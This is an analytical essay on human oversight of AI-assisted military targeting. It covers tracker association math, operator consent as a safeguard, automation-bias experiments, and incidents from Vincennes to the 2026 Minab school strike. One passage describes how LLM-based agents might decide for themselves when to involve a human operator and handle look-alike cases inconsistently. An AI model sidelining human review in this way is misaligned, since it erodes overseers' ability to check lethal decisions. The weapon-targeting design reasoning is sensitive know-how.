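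Newer guidance concentrates on testing and on defining which software must be assessed together with a learned model. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists a US guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, dated February 2025. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two bodies that write aviation standards, described ARP6983/ED-324, a guideline that treats one or more learned models and the data processing around them as a single unit for assurance. Under that approach, an engineer assessing the launcher classifier would have to include the software that crops and sharpens its images. At a British naval conference in June 2025, Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) still described "substantial assurance challenges" when machine learning enters safety-critical functions, in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*.

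SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from an American systems engineering research centre, recommends that testers try to disprove their own safety assumptions. They could use a search program to vary the fog, the camera angle and the load on a lorry until the classifier misidentifies the lorry as a launcher. Testers cannot include these failures in the 3,000-trial calculation, because the program searched for them deliberately, but designers can use them to identify conditions in which the weapon should not fire. SERC also wants designers to preserve human judgment, and to treat fallbacks, alerts and the means of switching a model off as parts of the system that auditors can trace.

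### When consent earns credit it does not deserve

Software category 3 assumes adequate ways to detect faults and redundant sources of information. A consent button provides neither if the operator sees only the classifier's label. A programme that struggles to prove its classifier safe still has an incentive to add one and argue that the software has moved from category 1 to category 3, because it could then do less analysis.

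An independent consent switch protects against a short circuit or a stray command without the operator having to detect the fault. The weapon has no power until somebody presses the switch, even if the operator isn't paying attention, so it is right to credit consent as a safeguard against these faults. When the software proposes the wrong truck, however, the switch protects the driver only if the operator notices the mistake, because otherwise the operator will press it on purpose.

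MIL-STD-882E gives reason for caution about relying on a human check. It ranks ways to reduce risk by effectiveness, with design changes at the top and procedures and training at the bottom. For catastrophic and critical hazards, it advises against relying only on training, signs, protective equipment and procedures, such as an instruction to "check the image before consenting".

Mutuel recommends a method that examines the operator's part more closely, called system-theoretic process analysis. It looks for hazards even when no component has failed, which suits a track swap, since every sensor and computer may be working as designed. Analysts consider four ways in which an action can be unsafe. Applied to consent, they are:

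- the operator withholds it while the launcher prepares to fire on a town;
- the operator gives it after the label has moved to a lorry;
- the operator gives it too early, too late or out of order;
- the operator keeps the switch pressed after the situation has changed.

Each of these leads to a design requirement, such as a fresh image after every junction or consent that expires after a few seconds. Mutuel cautions that the method is not a complete solution for AI.

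A programme could also measure what consent is worth. Suppose that the software wrongly proposes a release in 1 of every 1,000 trials, and that the operator catches a share c of those errors. The rate of wrongful releases is then

0.001 × (1 − c).

An operator who catches 90 per cent of the software's false proposals cuts the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but one who catches none leaves it unchanged, whatever category the programme has claimed. Showing a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence by testing the software alone would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Testers could show a catch rate above 90 per cent, with the same confidence, by inserting 29 false proposals into realistic missions if operators rejected all of them.

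This test requires little effort for such a large safety claim, and a board could reasonably demand it before accepting category 3. The false proposals would have to resemble the software's real mistakes, and the operators would have to be as busy and as accustomed to seeing correct proposals as on a mission. An operator who knows a test is under way will probably check proposals more carefully than one who has just approved 200 correct ones in a row.

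## Whether a person should also approve how sensor reports are joined into tracks

Neither the law of armed conflict nor the American safety standard requires a person to approve each track association. The case for requiring it anyway depends on how the software joins reports and whether a person could detect anything the software cannot.

### How software matches a report to a vehicle

The software that builds tracks, called a tracker, repeats the same steps with every sweep of the radar. Suppose the radar sweeps the road every four seconds and the launcher was last moving at 20 metres a second. The tracker predicts that the launcher has moved 80 metres since the last sweep. This prediction has a margin of error, because the earlier measurements were imprecise and the driver may have braked.

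The tracker then sets a gate around the prediction and ignores any report outside it, so it does not mistake a van two kilometres away for the launcher. If the gate is too narrow, a launcher that brakes hard falls outside it and the track may end. A gate that is too wide lets in reports from other vehicles.

For reports inside the gate, the tracker calculates a normalised distance, which is the gap between report and prediction divided by the error it expects. A gap of 30 metres is large for a track that is accurate to 10 metres and small for one that is accurate to 40. Trackers usually work with the square:

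d² = (reported position − predicted position)² / σ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gap, which allows for errors in both the prediction and the report.

Suppose the tracker predicts the launcher at 0 metres along the road and a lorry at 100 metres, with a σ of 40 metres for each. One report arrives, at 60 metres. The squared distance is (60/40)², or 2.25, from the launcher and (40/40)², or 1.0, from the lorry. Both are inside a typical gate of three standard deviations, which is 120 metres here. If the errors follow a bell curve, the likelihood of each match is proportional to e^(−d²/2), so the chance that the report came from the lorry is

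e^(−0.5) / (e^(−0.5) + e^(−1.125)) ≈ 0.65.

This assumes that one of the two vehicles produced the report and that both were equally likely to do so beforehand. If trees hid part of the lorry's stretch of road, making the launcher three times as likely as the lorry to show up on radar, the launcher would become the better match, with a probability of about 62 per cent.

The simplest trackers match each report to the nearest track. In this situation, they would assign the report to the lorry without recording that the choice was close, and they would be wrong 35 per cent of the time.

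Better trackers process all the reports from a sweep together. Suppose there is a second report at 115 metres and each vehicle produced one of the two. If the launcher is at 60 metres and the lorry at 115, the squared distances add up to about 2.4. If the vehicles are the other way round, the sum is about 9.3. The report at 60 metres looked more like the lorry when taken alone, but with both reports it is about 97 per cent likely to be the launcher.

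A tracker can also put off the choice by keeping several hypotheses. In one, the report at 60 metres comes from the launcher, and in another it comes from the lorry. If a later camera image fits the launcher hypothesis nine times better, the probability of that hypothesis rises from 35 to about 83 per cent. But each unresolved choice between two vehicles doubles the number of hypotheses, so ten choices produce 1,024. The tracker has to discard the least likely ones to keep up, and occasionally discards the true one.

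Software uses similar arithmetic to decide whether tracks from two radars follow the same vehicle. A slight misalignment in one radar can add another source of error. If that radar places everything 100 metres too far along the road, its track of the launcher will match the other radar's track of the lorry almost perfectly, and the software would wrongly join the two tracks with high confidence.

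### How a correct label ends up on a lorry

Suppose an operator correctly identifies the launcher from a clear image, and the tracker attaches the label "launcher" to its track. The launcher then meets a lorry at a junction where the tracker has a 0.35 chance of swapping the two. If the same two vehicles meet again at another such junction, the label is still correct if the tracker swaps them neither time or both times:

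0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545.

That figure includes a 12 per cent chance that a second mistake undoes the first. If the launcher meets a different lorry the second time, a second mistake cannot return the label to the launcher, and the probability falls to 0.42.

| Crossings since the identification | 35% chance of a swap, same lorry each time | 35% chance, different lorries | 5% chance, different lorries |
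|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.77 |

A 35 per cent chance is high, and most meetings on a road are easier to track. A tracker can easily tell apart two lorries that pass in opposite directions at a steady speed, because it has predicted both movements. But even if it swaps labels at only one crossing in twenty, a correct identification ends up on a lorry nearly a quarter of the time after five crossings.

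### The case for leaving association to software

If a system holds 200 tracks and updates each one every four seconds, it assigns 50 reports to tracks every second. If a person took two seconds to approve each assignment, keeping up would require 100 people working without a break. Nearly all of these decisions would be trivial, because one report would be close to one track's predicted position with nothing else nearby.

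In the difficult cases, a person looking at radar data would see a dot at 60 metres and two predicted positions, the same information the tracker has already used. Nobody can be more than 65 per cent certain from that information which track the dot belongs to. The operator's approval would attach a person's name to the decision without making it more accurate. An operator with a camera image could do better, but would then be identifying the truck rather than checking the tracker's calculation.

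Waiting for approval also makes it harder to match reports to tracks. A truck moving at 20 metres a second covers 200 metres in ten seconds. During that time the tracker's prediction of its position becomes less certain, so the gate, the area in which a report could belong to the track, widens and can include more vehicles.

### The argument that human judgment must start earlier

By the time software has combined the sensor reports, it has largely determined what the operator can see and judge. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, compares the operator to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left out video evidence of an alibi. The officer's choice of evidence, not the prosecutor's judgment, explains the charge. For Davidovic, human judgment counts only if it helps explain why a force struck one target and not another. Approving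 a strike based on machine-selected data does not meet that standard.

The argument is about agents built on large language models, which can plan their own steps and give tasks to sensors. In one of Davidovic's examples, which is very close to track association, a radar measures a vehicle at 45 miles an hour, a camera-based tracker measures one at 38, and the agent infers from context that they are probably the same vehicle. Conventional software would need a rule written for that pair of sensors.

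Davidovic worries mainly about who decides when to involve a person. An ordinary system calls an operator at confidence levels set by engineers. An agent can decide for itself when to ask, and may accept a lower confidence level because it has stored data showing that shade changed a vehicle's colour last time. It may then handle two situations differently even though they look the same to the operator, who cannot easily tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

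According to Davidovic, there is no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice, a command system that combines data from thousands of sensors, has such an agent at its core. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promises agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

A conventional tracker avoids much of this criticism. Its formula is fixed, people chose its gate, and engineers can replay the same reports and get the same answer. But an operator who sees only the word "launcher" after a junction is still in the prosecutor's position, because the tracker does not show the 35 per cent chance that it was wrong.

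The prosecutor needed to see the video but did not need to approve every step of the police investigation, and Davidovic does not propose approval of every step either. Davidovic argues that these agents process too much for anyone to supervise in real time and that a nominal sign-off is "little more than window-dressing". Davidovic considers it unrealistic to ban their use for combining battlefield data, and instead recommends new ways of testing, safeguards that are not left to the language model to interpret, and limits on how far human judgment may be removed from the outcome. These concerns are a good reason to keep such agents out of track association, or at least to restrict them, but a much weaker reason to add another approval step for an operator.

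### USS Vincennes and the changed track number

When the crew of USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, some of them believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. Two errors in linking information to tracks may help explain why. The official inquiry found one, and the evidence for the other comes mostly from later reconstruction.

An aircraft's transponder answers radio queries with a code. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), an operator selected the airliner's track at takeoff and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The equipment that read transponder replies did not follow the track. It kept monitoring the area near the airport at Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used, and picked up a military code. The investigators thought the code could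 have come from an aircraft on the ground. The operator attributed it to the airliner and reported an F-14.

A person made this association by hand and got it wrong. The ship's computer recorded only the airliner's civilian code throughout. The inquiry judged that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied on the computer alone. It recommended studying how to make the listening zone follow the selected track automatically, which would leave less of the association to the operator.

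The other possible error concerns the airliner's track number. The inquiry's timeline shows that Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, which soon changed to 4131. About five minutes after the airliner took off, an operator selected 4474 for five seconds. By then, 4474 was the number of another aircraft, 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots.

The published inquiry does not say that this change caused the shootdown. It attributes the false reports of a descent mainly to stress, which may have led crew members to unconsciously make the data fit the attack they expected. It also suggests that one of them may have confused range with altitude. The inquiry found that no two aircraft shared the number 4131 on the data link, but somebody could still have asked about the old number.

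Kristen Dotterway, a US Air Force captain, developed that possibility in a thesis four years later. According to the summary of the thesis in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992), the ship's system swapped the numbers of the airliner and a descending US Navy A-6 attack jet. The crew would then have read out a correct altitude for the wrong aircraft. Roberts thinks we may never know whether this or stress is the better explanation. *The Vicennes incident*, a later article, calls the swap "one possible explanation".

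Cox (2018), then the director of the US Navy's history office, is much more definite in *The Fog of War*, stating as fact that the captain asked about track 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. That report was true of a Navy jet returning to a carrier.

The recorded speed of 448 knots fits Cox's account, since the airliner was flying at only about 380. But the timeline shows just one operator selecting the old number, and only for five seconds. Analysts could not recover the data on what the captain selected on his own console. The effect of the number change on the decision to fire is therefore not well documented, although the change itself is.

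On either account, the radar followed the airliner correctly from take-off until the missiles hit. Requiring a person to approve each radar association would have given a busy crew more work without preventing the mistake. If Cox is right, a message telling the crew that track number 4474 now referred to a different aircraft might have prevented it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three aircrew. The official accounts do not show that a track swap caused either loss.

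The battery that hit a British Tornado on 22 March was following one real aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the system misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's descent matched the battery's criteria for such missiles, which covered types from all over the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's transponder was faulty and did not reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and had trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

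This was an error of identification, but the lack of other tracks to compare may have made it harder to catch. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew did not have the wider air picture. The Ministry of Defence found that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with that picture. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

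On 2 April a battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified an air defence coordination centre. The centre then wrongly designated the jet's flight path as a missile track, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Involving another headquarters did not stop the error, and a second opinion adds little if it relies on the same track as the first.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system as a whole and found that the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were "simply not there". It also criticised the batteries' largely automatic operation, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq, where they engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly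 what had gone wrong, so the failure to match tracks is a known weakness but not a proven cause of either loss.

Postol, writing from outside the government, proposes in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two similar radars following one aircraft can produce a false missile target. This explanation, which Postol calls a guess, would make association the central problem, because the software would have built a track for something that did not exist.

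The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over "major system actions", while the Vincennes inquiry wanted to automate a link that an operator had made by hand. These recommendations are compatible because the Vincennes operator in 1988 was doing a matching task that equipment could do better, whereas the Patriot crews had to decide whether to fire with little information beyond the software's label. Neither body recommended that a person approve individual track associations.

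### Involving a person only where it helps

The easiest improvement is to show the operator how doubtful a track is. The tracker in the example has already calculated the 65 per cent, so the screen could show it, along with the time since the truck last appeared on camera and the number of crossings since then. Nobody would have to approve anything. The operator needs percentages only for the few tracks that might lead to an attack, and showing them for all 200 would clutter the display.

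These figures are accurate only if the tracker's assumptions are. If the true standard deviation is 60 metres instead of 40, the lorry is only 57 per cent likely to have produced the report, but the screen still shows 65. If the radar is misaligned, the screen could show a high figure for a wrong match.

The system could also refer ambiguous matches to a person. If 2 per cent of assignments were ambiguous, 200 tracks would produce one question every second. If the system referred only those involving the track labelled "launcher", the operator would get one question every 200 seconds on average. That is manageable, though several questions may come at once in a town. The system would also need to point a camera at the junction before each question, because an operator who sees only the radar picture can only guess. The operator would never be asked about wrong matches to which the system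 had assigned high confidence.

Identifying the target again from a fresh image just before release can catch both kinds of error and helps fulfill the legal duty to verify targets.

Funk, Bamberger and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory wanted to follow a particular vehicle through towns, where buildings block the view and many vehicles look alike. In *Enabling Technologies for Small Unmanned Aerial System Engagement of Moving Urban Targets* (2012), they included a person in the step where the targeting sensors hand a track over to the weapon's own seeker, because they considered the risk of a wrong match there unacceptably high.

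In their design, small "hunter" drones search an area, and an operator selects a vehicle in the video from one of them. Other hunters can then observe the vehicle from different angles. If the operator judges it to be a threat, the local commander can launch an armed drone. When the vehicle appears in the armed drone's video, the operator compares that video with the hunter's and confirms that both show the same vehicle. The commander can decide to attack only after this confirmation.

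The operator therefore approves one association, at the point where a mistake would kill the wrong person, and judges it by comparing two live pictures. Funk and colleagues demonstrated the idea first in open country in California, then at a mock town on an army base, and finally in a military exercise in Nevada in 2010. Aviation rules kept small drones out of real cities, so the team built a simulation of urban flying. The flights showed that people and drones could carry out the sequence, but the operator's comparison would be harder on a street full of identical white vans.

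The earlier example gives an estimate of how much a last look helps. After two crossings with the same lorry, the label is wrong in 455 of every 1,000 missions. If the operator recognises, say, 90 per cent of the lorries from a fresh image, attacks on lorries fall from 455 to about 46.

The launcher also escapes in those 455 missions unless somebody finds it again. A last look protects the lorry driver, but keeping the launcher in view requires better tracking or more cameras. A commander who expects to rely on the last look therefore still has a reason to pay for a good tracker.

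The operator also has to look at the target late enough that the missile is unlikely to hit a different truck. If a missile takes 20 seconds to arrive, a truck moving at 20 metres a second travels 400 metres after release. If the missile cannot be diverted and its seeker might confuse two trucks, the operator should hold fire when there is a junction or a similar truck within 400 metres of the target.

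## Whether people identify targets better than machines and whether their approval is a real check

A final human check of the target protects a lorry driver only if the operator can tell a lorry from a launcher and is willing to overrule the software. That willingness matters a great deal when launchers are rare, because even a good classifier will misidentify many lorries as launchers.

### Why half the nominations can be wrong

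Suppose that 100 vehicles use the road, of which 5 are launchers and 95 are lorries. A classifier identifies each kind correctly 95 per cent of the time. On average, it nominates 4.75 launchers and 4.75 lorries as targets. Half of its nominations are therefore wrong, even though it classifies 95 per cent of the vehicles correctly.

Two hypothetical reviewers could check the vehicles the classifier nominates. One is right about 90 per cent of them and makes mistakes unrelated to the classifier's, while the other approves 95 per cent of whatever appears on the screen.

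| Who identifies the targets | Launchers attacked | Lorries attacked | Share of targets that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 4.75 | 4.75 | 50% |
| Person alone, right 90 per cent of the time | 4.50 | 9.50 | 32% |
| Classifier, then an independent reviewer | 4.28 | 0.48 | 90% |
| Classifier, then a reviewer who approves 95 per cent of everything | 4.51 | 4.51 | 50% |

The person in this example identifies targets less accurately than the classifier and would attack twice as many lorries if working alone. Yet adding that person as an independent reviewer removes nine in ten of the classifier's mistakes, though the reviewer also rejects about one real launcher in ten. A human check can therefore be worth having even where machines identify targets better than people do.

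The general rule is

odds after review = odds before review × a / b

where a is the share of correct nominations that the reviewer approves and b is the share of wrong ones. The odds here start at 1 to 1. For the independent reviewer, a/b is 0.9/0.1, so the odds become 9 to 1. For the reviewer who approves nearly everything, a/b is 1 and the odds stay where they were.

The figure of 90 per cent is probably too high. A classifier nominates the lorries that look most like launchers, which are also the ones most likely to fool a person. If 60 per cent of the wrongly nominated lorries carry a long pipe, and the reviewer accepts 80 per cent of these but only 10 per cent of the others, b rises to 0.52 and only 63 per cent of the approved targets are launchers. Testing a reviewer on ordinary traffic would not reveal this, because few lorries in ordinary traffic carry long pipes.

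### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it came from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Each participant learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten timed ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. Participants gave an answer and then, in most rounds, received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right and whether to describe its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants could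 then change their answer.

They switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

But switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, and these participants had good reason to want help. In practice they averaged 2.65 aircraft right out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5. The study shows how readily people defer to a machine when they can hardly do the task themselves, so it is a poor guide to how trained operators would behave.

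A later study tested people who could do the task. In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and reported the results in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians.

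In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to settle the answer, an estimated 8.3 per cent of cadets switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 per cent of civilians. These estimates adjust for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI. Cadets also treated advice roughly as one would want an officer to. They switched nearly twice as often when told that the source was thoroughly tested, and it made little difference to them whether the source was a human or an AI.

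Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and infer that distrust was the more common error. This figure is hard to interpret. The 516 trials counted for the cadets roughly equal the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

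The result on wrong advice is encouraging, but three features of the experiment made resisting wrong advice easier than it would be in a targeting cell. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator reviewing nominations usually sees the label first. The advice was wrong about half the time, and no participant had spent a shift watching the system give correct answers.

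The last difference may matter most. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people consistently made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If this holds for targeting, improving the classifier will tend to weaken the human check on its remaining mistakes.

The kind of help the software gives also matters. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 people matched weapons to targets using software that was sometimes wrong. When the software was fairly reliable, its errors harmed people's decisions more if it recommended a choice than if it only organised the information. The sample is small, but the finding suggests showing the operator the truck and the evidence before the software's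 label, "launcher".

### Faster plans and the time to check them

In a series of trials in 2025, the US Air Force tested how people and AI plan attacks together. In the second trial, according to the US Department of War, seven teams built software to help operators match weapons and other means of attack to targets. Two of the companies involved each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, according to the Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The software was about as accurate as people.

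The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third trial, machines drew up whole plans in less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were workable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were workable. Although this compares the best machine with typical people, the gap is wide.

The trials tested planning, not identification. A plan can match the right missile to a truck, allow for fuel and choose a safe route even if the truck has been misidentified. The trials also show how little a reviewer might contribute at such speeds. A reviewer who tried to read 6,000 solutions in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. A person could instead look at one recommended solution per problem, but the software would then discard the other 300 or so without anyone seeing them.

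### Three misidentifications by people

People also misidentify targets that no machine has nominated. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, counted 42 dead.

US military investigators found that the crew had been looking for a different building, a few hundred metres away, which they believed the Taliban held. The gunship had moved farther out because of a suspected missile attack, and from there the intended building's coordinates led the crew to an open field. They chose the nearest large building that fitted a spoken description. When the gunship came closer, the coordinates lined up with the correct building, but the crew stayed with their choice.

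The crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the no-strike list. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had the list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates were on it. The headquarters needed to do a simple search, which software could have done at once. The crew had a different task, which was to act on evidence that contradicted what they believed.

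In the second case, the drone crews had far more time. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Crews had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver, who in fact worked for an aid organisation, was preparing a bomb attack for Islamic State.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no breach of the law of war. He attributed the strike to confirmation bias, errors in execution and poor communication. Confirmation bias means reading new evidence as support for what one already believes, so eight hours of watching seemed to confirm the identification. A child was visible on video about two minutes before the launch, though Said considered the child easy to miss. Among other changes, he recommended assigning someone on the strike team to challenge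 the identification.

In the third case, which took place at sea, the crew had more equipment and less time than the operators in the first two. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F fighter over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The strike group had faced drones and cruise missiles from Yemen's Houthi forces that night, and the attack came earlier than the crew expected, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

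Equipment failures contributed to the misidentification. The ship's identification systems failed an average of 11 times a day, according to one account of the investigation in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. But in its summary, the U.S. Navy emphasises people, blaming too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and, on the cruiser, a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake.

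Task & Purpose quotes the investigators' finding that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". Ubirata Online reports that the captain had lost track of the situation and the team in the combat information centre could not help him regain it. The investigators concluded that the decisions to shoot were wrong given all the information available to the captain.

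In each of these cases, as on the USS Vincennes in 1988, somebody had evidence that could have stopped the attack, or could easily have obtained it. The cases therefore undermine the idea that putting a person in the chain is enough to prevent mistaken attacks. They don't give a human error rate, because nobody has counted how often people identified targets correctly or rightly refused to attack.

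### Machine identification outside the test range

Public figures on how well machines identify targets in the field are scarce and old. The best-known figures are for Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to find objects in drone video and now combines many kinds of intelligence for targeting. According to Pentagon data that Air Force Times cites from a 2024 Bloomberg report, Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In the same data, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather.

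The software has had more than two years to improve since then, so these numbers do not describe Maven today, but they show that performance can halve when the weather changes. Each accuracy figure also combines launchers that the system missed with lorries that it wrongly nominated, so it does not show how common each error is. A commander needs that breakdown most, because only a wrong nomination can lead to a missile strike on a lorry driver.

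A high score in testing would not settle the question either. Suppose testers show the 95 per cent classifier 500 launchers and 500 lorries. It nominates 475 launchers and 25 lorries, so 95 per cent of its nominations are correct. On the road, where one vehicle in twenty is a launcher, only half of its nominations are correct, even though its error rates are the same. If haze then raises its error rate on lorries from 5 to 15 per cent, it nominates three lorries for every launcher.

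Enemy camouflage can also make test results misleading. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. People may have trouble with the same camouflage, so this doesn't prove that they identify targets better than machines.

The longest record of machine-assisted strikes comes from Somalia, where the United States introduced Maven in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites the monitoring group Airwars, which documented 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven, and 153 strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52.

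These figures do not show that Maven caused the increase. Strikes in part of Somalia had to meet a standard of near certainty until President Trump designated it an "area of active hostilities", shortly before Maven arrived. But the figures don't support the claim that the software made strikes safer, and Shabibi found no evidence for it in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The number of strikes that Maven aided is still secret, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026).

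Shabibi also describes a strike that shows the difference between detecting a vehicle and identifying it as a target. During the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and severed the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

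If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people then had to work out who was in it during a raid in which most of the surveillance was pointed elsewhere. A machine that finds more objects gives people more to identify, and can do so when they are least able to identify them.

### Nominated targets in Gaza

Israel has used two programs in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters. Citing interviews with intelligence officers, the Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that operators often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, although they knew that about 10 per cent of the names were wrong. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target separately.

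Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in *The Washington Post*, think the account of decisions made in seconds was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement.

It is therefore well established that software nominated targets, but how carefully people checked them is disputed. The two accounts point to different remedies. Better training or more time might help if operators approved names with little checking. But if commanders had decided to accept a certain error rate, an operator who approved a doubtful name was following orders, and training against automation bias would not have changed the result.

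### The school at Minab

The 2026 American campaign against Iran is better documented, though mostly through leaks. Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, the programme's targeting software, to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. American forces struck thousands of targets in a short time.

On 28 February, at the start of the war, American forces hit a girls' school in Minab by mistake. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, but for years satellite images had shown a dividing wall, separate entrances and a playground. Chennamkulath (2026) reports in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that some analysts noticed these changes, but nobody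 entered them in the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

Three sources told CNN that the software staff used to develop targets displayed repeated warnings to check outdated intelligence, as The New Arab reports in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*.

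AI's contribution is less clear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, while the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both could be true. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had also considered whether any AI model was to blame. It explained that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October.

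Officials familiar with that inquiry told Bloomberg that it found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. The outdated intelligence seems the most basic cause. It would also have misled a human planner working from a paper file, while a classifier that looked at a fresh image might have spotted the playground. If AI did any harm, it was probably by increasing the number of targets that people had to approve and reducing the time they spent on each.

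In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, the standard in Article 57. The argument is strong if the leaks are accurate, because commanders had warnings that specified exactly what to check, and a recent satellite image would have been enough to check it.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The software could work well if it compares each record with recent images and blocks any target whose record is too old. It would add little if it only compares database entries that came from the same source, or if commanders can dismiss its alerts as easily as they dismissed the earlier ones.

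### What makes approval a real check

A reviewer can catch a wrong nomination, like a track swap, only with evidence that did not contribute to the error. At Minab, analysts had such evidence, but their observations never reached the database. At Kunduz, the evidence was a pair of coordinates that the crew had already decided to ignore.

When the operator sees the software's answer also matters. As in the West Point experiment, the operator could look at the truck and record an answer before seeing the software's. This takes a few more seconds, but it gives the commander a record of how often the two disagree. If they never disagree over several hundred trucks, the operator is probably adding nothing.

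The second judge in the calculation could be another classifier. If it used a different sensor and different training pictures, it could also cut the number of lorries attacked, and would do so faster than a person. But two classifiers may share an undiscovered weakness, such as a tendency to recognise sand instead of launchers. A person is also more likely to know something that neither classifier was built to consider, for example that a funeral is taking place in the village that afternoon.

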